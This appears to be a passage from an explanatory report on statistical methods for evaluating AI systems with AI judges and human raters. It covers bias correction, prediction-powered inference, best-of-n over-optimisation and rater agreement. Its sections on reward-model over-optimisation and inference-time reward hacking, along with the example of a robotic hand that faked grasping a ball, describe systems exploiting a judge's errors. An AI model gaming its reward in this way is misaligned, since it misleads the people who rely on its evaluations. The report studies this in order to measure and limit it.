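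In the example, the judge reports an accuracy of 86.5%. It would report 20% for a system that is always wrong and 90% for one that is always right, a range of 70 points. Subtracting 20 from 86.5 leaves 66.5, and dividing that by 70 gives the true accuracy of 95%. For the comparison of two outputs, the same steps turn 65% into (65 − 25) ÷ 50 = 80%.

The error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that have both a human label and a verdict from the judge. The correction assumes the human labels are correct, so it can't remove mistakes in them.

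Near the ceiling, the corrected accuracy is very sensitive to the true positive rate. If the calibration set puts that rate at 88% instead of 90%, the corrected accuracy becomes 97.8%, and the estimated shortfall drops from 5 points to 2.2. At 86%, the formula gives an impossible accuracy of 100.8%. *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2018) shows that the most likely accuracy is then 100%, which justifies capping the estimate there, but a system with a real shortfall of 5 points would then appear perfect.

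### Error bars that miss the truth

Ordinary error bars do not reflect misclassification bias. In Goldberg's simulation, 70% of a large collection of photographs contain a pet, and raters mark a random sample of 1,000. They recognise 90% of the pets and mistakenly see one in 5% of the other photographs. On average they report 64%, with 95% error bars running from 61% to 67%, which exclude the true figure. The error bars account for chance in which photographs were sampled, but are calculated as if the raters were always right.

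The corrected estimates varied more between runs because Goldberg also had to estimate the raters' error rates, using 200 expert-labelled photographs of each kind. Even so, their typical error was 2.6 points, compared with 6.1 for the raw figure. In a similar simulation of a search engine, Goldberg and colleagues found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 5% of the time, while corrected intervals contained it 95% of the time.

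A corrected interval has to allow for chance in the test answers and in both parts of the calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* builds one from this approximate variance, with small adjustments that make it more accurate for small samples:

variance = [R(1 − R)/n + A² × T(1 − T)/m₁ + (1 − A)² × F(1 − F)/m₀] ÷ (T − F)²

R is the reported rate, A is the corrected accuracy, and T and F are the judge's true and false positive rates. The judge has marked n test answers, and the calibration set contains m₁ correct answers and m₀ wrong ones. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, the resulting intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level of accuracy. The ordinary interval almost never contained it, except near the crossover, where the reported rate is right without correction.

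In the formula, when A is 0.95, uncertainty about the true positive rate has a weight of 0.90, and uncertainty about the false positive rate has a weight of 0.0025. For a system near its ceiling, human labels are therefore useful mainly for estimating how often the judge rejects correct answers.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference skips the two error rates and estimates the judge's average error directly. Suppose people label 200 random answers from the 95% system, and the judge marks the same 200. If the sample is typical, the people accept 95% and the judge 86.5%, so the judge is 8.5 points too low. The judge then marks another 1,000 answers and again reports 86.5%. Adding back the 8.5 points gives 95%:

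estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled set)

A tuned version, called PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight:

estimate = human rate + weight × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled set)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth, and in this example it is only about 0.24. The next table uses the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper to show what each method would achieve there.

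| Method | Average estimate of the shortfall from 100% | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts on 1,000 answers | 13.5 points | ±2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5 points | ±6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5 points | ±4.8 |
| 200 human labels, no judge | 5 points | ±3.0 |
| PPI++ | 5 points | ±2.8 |

The raw figure is the most precise estimate, but it is the only one that is wrong on average. Two of the three corrections are less precise than the human labels alone, so an evaluator who has the 200 labels would do better to ignore the judge than to use either correction. The judge's 1,000 extra verdicts improve precision only with PPI++, and the improvement is small.

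In January 2026 Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference never has a larger variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that the two are equal only when the judge is perfect. For right-or-wrong labels, PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance that any standard estimator can achieve. The differences are greatest with poor judges, because the formula for the Rogan–Gladen variance divides by J squared. In simulations where the judge was right 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. In the Chatbot Arena contests, with a tenth of the votes used for calibration, 90% intervals on a 100-point scale were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

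These results assume that the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs under test. Suppose an evaluator instead collects 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to study how the judge errs. On this balanced set, the judge reports 55% when the truth is 50%, an apparent overestimate of 5 points. Prediction-powered inference subtracts those 5 points from 86.5% and gives 81.5%, a shortfall of 18.5 points, which is worse than no correction. Rogan–Gladen still gives 95%, because it needs only the judge's two error rates, which don't depend on how many of the answers are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends Rogan–Gladen for this reason. PPI++ is better with a random sample, while Rogan–Gladen is safer when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the outputs under test but the judge's error rates stay the same.

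The same paper works out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right at least 85.4% of the time if the system's true accuracy is 50%, which is the most favourable case. The requirement rises to 95.8% if the system's accuracy is 95%, and approaches 100% as the system's accuracy approaches 100%. None of seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another comparison benchmark.

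Much of the difficulty comes from having to estimate the judge's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether a system's failure rate is below a set limit. Suppose the limit is 10%. The judge in the example would reject 17% of the answers from a system exactly at that limit, so the evaluator needs to see clearly fewer rejections than that before approving a system. If the error rates are known exactly, and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of approving a system at the limit, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 15.0%, and the example system passes with 13.5% rejections. If the error rates are estimated from the 200 labelled answers, the threshold drops to 12.7% and the same system fails, even though its true failure rate is half the limit. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap" and found it in every practical method they compared,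 including versions of prediction-powered inference.

### When the judge is no better than the system

Human labels are the expensive part, so it matters how many of them a judge can replace. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the answer depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With a random sample of human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best unbiased method makes each human label worth at most

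1 ÷ (1 − correlation²)

labels. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.20, so 200 labels do the work of 250.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right. The squared correlation then can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. For example, suppose the judge and the system are each right 95% of the time, and the judge makes only the least harmful kind of mistake, which is rejecting correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it rejects all 50 wrong ones and 50 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. Even in this favourable case, the squared correlation is only 0.47, and each human label is worth 1.9 labels used without the judge.

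Tests with real models gave similar or smaller savings. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, and MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbots' answers, the best possible savings factor was below two in nearly every case. The exception was when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little, but the factor stayed below two for models as good as the judge.

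The factor-of-two limit on the saving doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to a factor of four. The limit also applies to people, and Dorner and colleagues point out that labels from crowdworkers less accurate than the system add little compared with true labels.

A judge's agreement rate is a poor guide to its usefulness. A judge that accepts everything agrees with the truth on 95% of the example system's answers, while the judge used so far agrees on 89.5%. Yet the judge that accepts everything would report no shortfall for any system and wouldn't reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with 90% agreement can score one system 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, which could hide a true lead of nearly 20 points.

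A judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own can even reverse a ranking. Suppose several systems answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right whenever the judge is right. They differ only on questions where the judge is wrong, so every additional correct answer counts as a mistake, and the best system gets the lowest score. The simple shrinkage by J no longer holds here because the judge's error rates change from system to system.

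### One calibration set for two systems

Goldberg and colleagues describe a comparison at eBay whose result depended heavily on the raters' error rates. Raters marked the top results for searches from January and February 2015. The share they found relevant rose from 62.6% to 63.9%, and a standard test gave a p-value of 0.011, which made chance an unlikely explanation. An in-house expert then re-marked 143 results, which gave estimates of 73% for the raters' true positive rate and 20% for their false positive rate. Correcting for these errors changed the shares to 80.5% and 82.8%, a wider gap than before, but the p-value rose to 0.841.

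That increase depends on the questionable assumption that the errors in the two corrected shares were independent. Each share had a standard error of about 9 points because there were so few expert labels, and both relied on the same estimated error rates. If the raters erred at the same rates in both months, a mistake in those estimates moves both shares in the same direction and has little effect on whether they differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives a formula for this situation, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The higher p-value is reasonable only if the error rates may have differed between the months, which is possible because the contractor might have used different raters.

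Reusing one calibration set for two systems saves labels, but it can cause large errors if the judge treats the systems differently. Suppose an evaluator calibrates the judge on the 95% system and then applies the same error rates to a second system, which is also 95% accurate. Because of the second system's writing style, the judge accepts 87% of its correct answers instead of 90%. The judge accepts 83.65% of its answers overall, which the correction turns into 90.9%, so the system appears to fall 9.1 points short instead of 5. The 3-point change in the true positive rate has caused a 4.1-point error because the correction divides by a J of 0.7. With a J of 0.1, the error would be 28.5 points.

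Fiedler found an equally severe failure with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, which supplies the correct answers. An AI judge, Mistral Large, was given their reasoning with the final answer removed. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's, even though Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
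|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 points | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled a difference that already had the wrong sign. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful, because J for Gemma was only 0.09. PPI++ found the right winner but exaggerated its lead threefold. Fiedler shows that PPI++ with a shared calibration set becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction, so sharing the set wouldn't have helped.

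Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before sharing any calibration, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems. Sharing can still be unsafe when the values are similar. On the mathematics questions, the data were consistent with equal values of J and the two models were within 0.3 points of each other in accuracy, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

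The same problem can arise within a single system when a judge picks the best of several outputs. As with scores, this selection favours outputs the judge overrates, so error rates measured on ordinary outputs don't apply to the picks. The evaluator needs human labels for a sample of the picks.

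## Experiments with reward models and AI judges

Most experiments that measure how much a judge's errors lower the quality of the chosen output use a stand-in for true quality, because nobody can observe it. A weaker judge scores several outputs for each prompt and picks one, while a stronger judge or a stored set of reference labels supplies the "true" quality of every candidate. Researchers then compare the pick with the average candidate and the best one to find how much of the possible improvement the weaker judge recovered and how much it missed.

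### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the basic design for this research. It used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judges. The gold model scored pairs of answers from a GPT-3 model and labeled the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to pick the best of n answers. As n grew, the proxy's score for its pick kept rising, but the gold score for the same pick rose at first and then flattened or fell.

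A simple formula fitted the gold curve:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the system normally writes. It grows slowly, from 1.35 with 16 candidates to 3.16 with 60,000. α is the initial rate of gain, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

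The table below applies the formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration. It assumes that true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Candidates | Quality of the judge's pick, above average | Quality of the best candidate, above average | Shortfall of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 1.77 | 0.87 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 2.65 | 1.65 |
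| 1,000 | 0.95 | 3.24 | 2.29 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 4.27 | 3.61 |

The selected candidate improves until the number of candidates, n, reaches about 150, but the best candidate improves faster, so the gap between them grows with each row of the table. A developer who sees the selected candidate's quality rise with n can't conclude that the gap is shrinking.

The size of the problem depended mostly on the judge. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter model that generated the answers with a 6-billion-parameter one mattered less. Selection improved the larger model's answers less, but their gold score peaked at almost the same d, and the proxy overstated the quality of the answers it picked by almost the same amount.

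Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. They varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any n. This peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added a little less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the training labels, although the fit was slightly looser.

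### Estimating best-of-n from one pool

Running best-of-n afresh many times for every value of n would be wasteful. OpenAI describes a cheaper method in a post on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The evaluator draws one pool of N outputs, ranks them by the judge's score, and considers every possible group of n. The output ranked i from the bottom wins a group when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 outputs below it. Its weight is the share of groups that it wins:

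weight = C(i − 1, n − 1) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The weighted average of the outputs' true qualities is then an unbiased estimate of what best-of-n would deliver.

Suppose a judge ranks the four lease summaries so that their true qualities, from its lowest-scored to its highest-scored, are 6, 4, 8 and 6. Of the six possible pairs, the judge picks the lowest-scored summary in none and the others in one, two and three respectively. Best-of-2 therefore averages (4 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 6) ÷ 6 = 6.33. The same method gives 6 for a single draw, 6.5 for best-of-3 and 6 for best-of-4, so average quality can rise and then fall even in a pool of four. With a perfect judge, the figures would be 6, 7, 7.5 and 8.

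Both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used this estimator, which varies less than repeated fresh draws. But it relies on fewer outputs as n approaches N. In the example, the best-of-4 figure depends only on the top-ranked summary. The method also needs true qualities or a stand-in for them. An evaluator who uses the judge's own scores instead gets the maximum estimate, with its upward error.

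### How extra candidates do harm

When quality and noise were both normal, as in the earlier example of 16 outputs, drawing more outputs always improved the judge's pick. Gao and colleagues similarly proved that if quality is normal and the judge's independent error is either normal or confined to a narrow range, a higher proxy score means higher expected quality. Their gold scores fell, so their proxies' errors must have been of another kind.

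A judge's errors may have heavier tails than quality does, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². The largest error is typically about 10 among 100 outputs and about 100 among 10,000, while the quality of the best output rises only from 2.5 to 3.9. With enough candidates, the output with the largest error almost always gets the top score. Because the error is unrelated to quality, that output is no better on average than a random one. The gain in quality from selection therefore disappears as the number of candidates grows, even though the top score keeps rising.

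Independent errors in a judge's scores, however extreme, can't make the output it selects worse on average than a random one, because higher quality still raises an output's chance of selection. If the selected outputs are worse on average than random ones, the judge must be giving its highest scores to outputs that are worse than usual. Gao and colleagues think unusual outputs caused most of the decline they saw. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

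Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit on how large the shortfall can get. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most

A ÷ n + √(n × E)

where E is the judge's mean squared error on ordinary outputs, and A is larger when the system rarely produces good ones. The first part shrinks as n grows because the candidates are more likely to include a good output. The second part grows because they are also more likely to include one that the judge badly overrates. Suppose one output in 1,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score of 1, and the judge is right about all the others, which score less. Its mean squared error is only 0.001. Best-of-10 returns a worthless output 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time and best-of-5,000 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss grows with n roughly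 as fast as the second part allows.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decline to the winner's curse. Its main theorem is that true quality changes direction at most once as n, the number of candidates, grows. An evaluator with some true labels could then search for the single best n. However, the paper states the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose outputs are good if the judge's scores place them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The chance of picking a good output is 40% with one candidate, 61% with three, 7% with thirty and 99% with 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem needs a further condition, such as that average quality changes direction at most once as the judge's score rises.

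Best-of-n looks better when success is measured by win rate, meaning how often the pick beats an ordinary output from the same system. Sriraman and Block (2026) used this measure in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, and measured the judge's error by how often it puts two ordinary outputs in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does essentially as well as any method can, although too large an n still does harm. The result doesn't carry over to shortfall. Sriraman and Block also show that relying on a judge that orders most pairs correctly can still lose a lot of expected quality, because a few of its mistakes may be severe.

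### More cautious selection

Several methods limit the damage by giving less weight to extreme scores. One picks an output at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be picked. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found that this reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor. Huang and colleagues designed a random selection rule whose guarantee does not get worse as n grows. According to Sriraman and Block, however, ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better or needed fewer samples in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

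In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representations of ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, and the size of its error is the penalty. They tested the method on answers from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512, in that order.

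| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Here, whether the answer was correct stood in for true quality, so these falls are not quirks of a gold model. The last column shows that on two of the three tests, choosing the most ordinary-looking answer and ignoring the reward model's score worked better than combining that criterion with the score. The combination did best on GSM8K, the only test on which the penalty network was trained.

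### Overall agreement and choices within a prompt

A judge can also fail at selection under less extreme conditions. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied selection among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. An AI judge, identified in the paper as GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100. The study used stored reference labels to represent true quality.

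Across all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels, a level many developers would accept. But its recovery was only 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%), so nearly four-fifths of the shortfall from choosing at random remained. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The overall correlation is misleading because it partly reflects differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every system and others get poor ones, and a judge can notice this without being able to tell which of the four answers to a prompt is best. Landesberg removed these differences by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and labels. The correlation between what remained, called the within-prompt correlation, was 0.27.

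Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is a weighted sum:

overall correlation = √(0.74 × 0.81) × correlation between prompt averages + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within-prompt correlation

The second part is 0.22 × 0.27, so agreement within prompts contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47. A judge unable to tell which answer to a prompt was best could still reach 0.41.

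If quality and scores are normally distributed and there are no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, whatever the number of candidates. This is equivalent to the earlier rule for the split estimate, because the correlation between scores and quality is the square root of reliability when all the error is noise. The predicted recovery here is 27%, but the actual recovery is 21%. Landesberg attributes the difference to ties and departures from the normal model.

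Recovery also depends on the candidate answers. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge had become no better at choosing between the serious answers. In a pilot that used four answers from a single model, which is how developers usually run best-of-n, recovery was only 2.2% despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The pilot had 24 prompts, too few to trust the exact figure.

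Rescaling the scores doesn't solve the problem, because a correction that turns higher scores into higher corrected scores leaves the order of the answers unchanged. In tests with five judges, this kind of correction raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 points.

### Ties and direct comparisons

The judge used only about 20 different scores and tied 66.5% of the pairs of competing answers, while the labels tied only 16.1%. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the choice between them was random. Ties can lead to a worse pick even when the judge never puts two answers in the wrong order. In Landesberg's example, four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties them all, a random pick averages 0.74, which is 0.16 below the best answer.

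Landesberg blames the coarse scale, but a simulation in the same paper suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Reducing continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. A judge that gives most answers the same few scores leaves much of its scale unused.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 matched pairs and raised best-of-2 recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate scores tied but the labels differed, the comparison nearly always produced a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the choice easy.

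The advantage did not hold in a stricter test with four answers, in which the judge compared every answer with every other. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini's recovery was 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. The comparisons used about twice as much text. The 79.8% is hard to reconcile with the 21.0% in the main experiment, which supposedly came from the same judge with the same kind of score.

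Landesberg also ran five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation within prompts was lower than the overall correlation for every judge, but it varied too much between judges for the 21% to represent AI judges in general. On 512 mathematics prompts with known answers, recovery was 30%. Landesberg acknowledges that the main experiment used a single scoring method with few distinct scores, and that the labels are themselves only a proxy for quality. The study also covers only one round of selection with a fixed judge, not training in which a system gradually adapts to the judge.

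### Judges that contradict themselves

Some of an AI judge's error is noise that can be reduced by averaging repeated runs. The amount of noise depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In Yagubyan's experiment with two older OpenAI models, verdicts flipped in 13.3% and 13.9% of repeated runs at a temperature of 1, and in 2.8% and 7.9% at zero. The remaining flips probably came from small variations in how the provider's computers ran the model. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* found a similar range, with judges giving the same verdict more than 95% of the time at zero and as little as 70% of the time at 1.

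More recent measurements suggest averaging helps less than these flip rates imply. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Repeated calls to the same model had a kappa of 0.886 to 0.969 with one another, even at a temperature of 1. Single calls had a kappa of only 0.56 to 0.75 with human raters, so averaging could not remove most of the disagreement with humans.

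*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited AI judges that score essays and found that the temperature setting caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between a judge's repeated scores. But raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 barely changed how severe each judge was, with average shifts of at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale.

Consistency is also a poor way to choose between judges. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B had a higher exact consistency over three runs than Qwen 2.5 7B (97.3% against 92.3%), but its scores were further from human ratings. Averaging repeated scores does break many ties. When Landesberg averaged five scores for each answer, the share of prompts with a tie at the top fell from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the new winners were little better than a random pick from the tied answers.

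### Errors in the stand-in

Labels also contain errors, which can make a judge look better or worse than it is. Suppose quality and the judge's error each have a variance of 1, and all variables are normally distributed. The judge's true recovery is then 71%. If the labels have errors with a variance of 0.5 that are unrelated to the judge's, the measured recovery is 58%. If the label errors have the same variance but are also part of the judge's error, making up half of its variance, the measured recovery is 87%.

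Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the gold model's labels, so any errors in those labels counted as correct. They acknowledge that the design can't capture the difference between the labels and what people really want. Human labels can also differ from what people want. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without doing so, and a gold model trained on such feedback would give that behavior high scores.

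Shared error is most likely when the judge and the system it judges are the same model. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, checked this on programming tasks, using tests to determine whether the programs were correct. They found that GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by 6.5 percentage points, even after they had calibrated its scores on another set of outputs.

The same paper gives reason to doubt some of the best-of-4 results. Landesberg took the reference labels as given from an earlier project, and Landesberg and Narayan describe what appears to be the same set of prompts and answers. In their study, GPT-5 produced the labels by scoring each answer once at a temperature of 1, and the judge under test was the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano. If the labels are the same, GPT-5.2's high recovery of 69.4% may partly reflect preferences it shares with GPT-5.

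The 21.0% recovery may not come from GPT-5's scores either. A correlation of only 0.47 between GPT-5's scores and its own labels would be strange, since its successor reached 0.87. In a separate test against labels from GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 nano's correlations were 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, very close to the main results. If the main scores came from GPT-4.1 nano, the rise in recovery from 21% to 61% would reflect a change of judge as well as the move to direct comparisons. That would also explain why GPT-5 did so much better in the 40-prompt test.

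## Studies of human raters

Many studies use human ratings instead of a stronger model's labels to represent true quality. People make mistakes too, and open-ended work usually has no answer key that would reveal them, but evaluators can still measure how often raters disagree.

### How often raters agree

Early experiments in training language models on human preferences found only moderate agreement between raters. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid workers to choose the better of two summaries. The workers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Agreement between researchers was about 65% on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest, where a person had written one of them.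 *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) cites 60% agreement between researchers in an earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues. Ouyang and colleagues, whose 2022 paper introduced InstructGPT, reported about 73% agreement among the workers who supplied its training data and 77% among a separate group.

Recent agreement rates are not much higher, and they depend heavily on the task. *TaP* (2025) found agreement of nearly 80% on pairs of chatbot answers. Experts in GDPval, the test of professional work described earlier, agreed 71% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time.

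Raters sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often correct for chance with kappa or the similar Krippendorff's alpha. With two equally common choices, raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 56% agreement becomes (56 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.12, close to the alpha of 0.118 in the persuasion study, and 77% becomes 0.54. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of AI dialogues about dementia care and had a kappa of 0.52.

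### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two raters each pick the better output with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If they do better than chance, this gives

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2

| Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of each, if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|
| 56% | 67% |
| 73% | 84% |
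| 80% | 89% |

The formula can convert agreement into accuracy only if raters make their judgements independently. Two raters who always pick the longer answer will agree every time, however often the longer answer is worse. When Stiennon's researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. The discussion may have corrected mistakes, but it also made their judgements dependent, so the formula can't convert that 95% into an accuracy.

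An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. In the persuasion study, the judge matched the majority of raters 72% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 56% of the time. Part of this gap arises because a majority is more reliable than a single rater. If each rater is right 67% of the time, a majority of three is right 75% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match it only 75% of the time. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which had experts and AI judges rate emotional support from chatbots, warns that an AI can agree with an average of experts more than two experts agree with each other, even if it is no better than either of them. A fairer test sets one person aside and compares both that person and the AI with everyone else. In the persuasion study, the AI agreed with the others at least as often as the person did in 84.1% of such comparisons. This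 is good evidence that the AI was about as consistent with popular opinion as a typical rater, though popular opinion may be wrong.

### Machine translation and human parity

Translation is a useful field for testing raters because its researchers have compared AI output with good human work for years. In 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English, because raters scored its sentences as highly as a professional's. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk re-examined the claim that year by asking professional translators to compare the same human and machine translations, sometimes as isolated sentences and sometimes as whole documents. The translators had no significant preference on accuracy when they saw isolated sentences, but they preferred the human versions when they saw whole documents. Raters who see only one sentence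 can't tell that a name changes spelling between paragraphs or that a pronoun refers to the wrong person.

Expertise mattered as well as context. In 2021 Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark individual errors in translations from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, and their ranking differed substantially from the one WMT had obtained from crowd workers. Some automatic metrics matched the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

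According to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), crowd workers who score a translation against a reference version tend to mark down human translations that depart from its wording and to favour literal machine translations. This judge bias specifically lowers the scores of skilled human work.

Machine translation has since improved a lot. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked up how the human translation ranked in WMT evaluations that used detailed error marking. It came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Raters found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. Human translations did better in 2024 under a simpler rating method. According to *Findings of the WMT2024 General MT Task* (2024), they were in the winning group, meaning statistically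 indistinguishable from the best, in seven of 11 language pairs.

The 2025 results, which Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report, put human translation in the winning group in only six of 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in that group in 14 of 16 pairs. The raters' backgrounds varied by language, and sorting the results by background gives a striking pattern:

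| Raters | Language pairs with a human translation | Human translation in the winning group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators or linguists | 6 | 5 |
| Bilingual workers from a paid crowd platform | 6 | 1 |
| University linguists, researchers and students | 3 | 0 |

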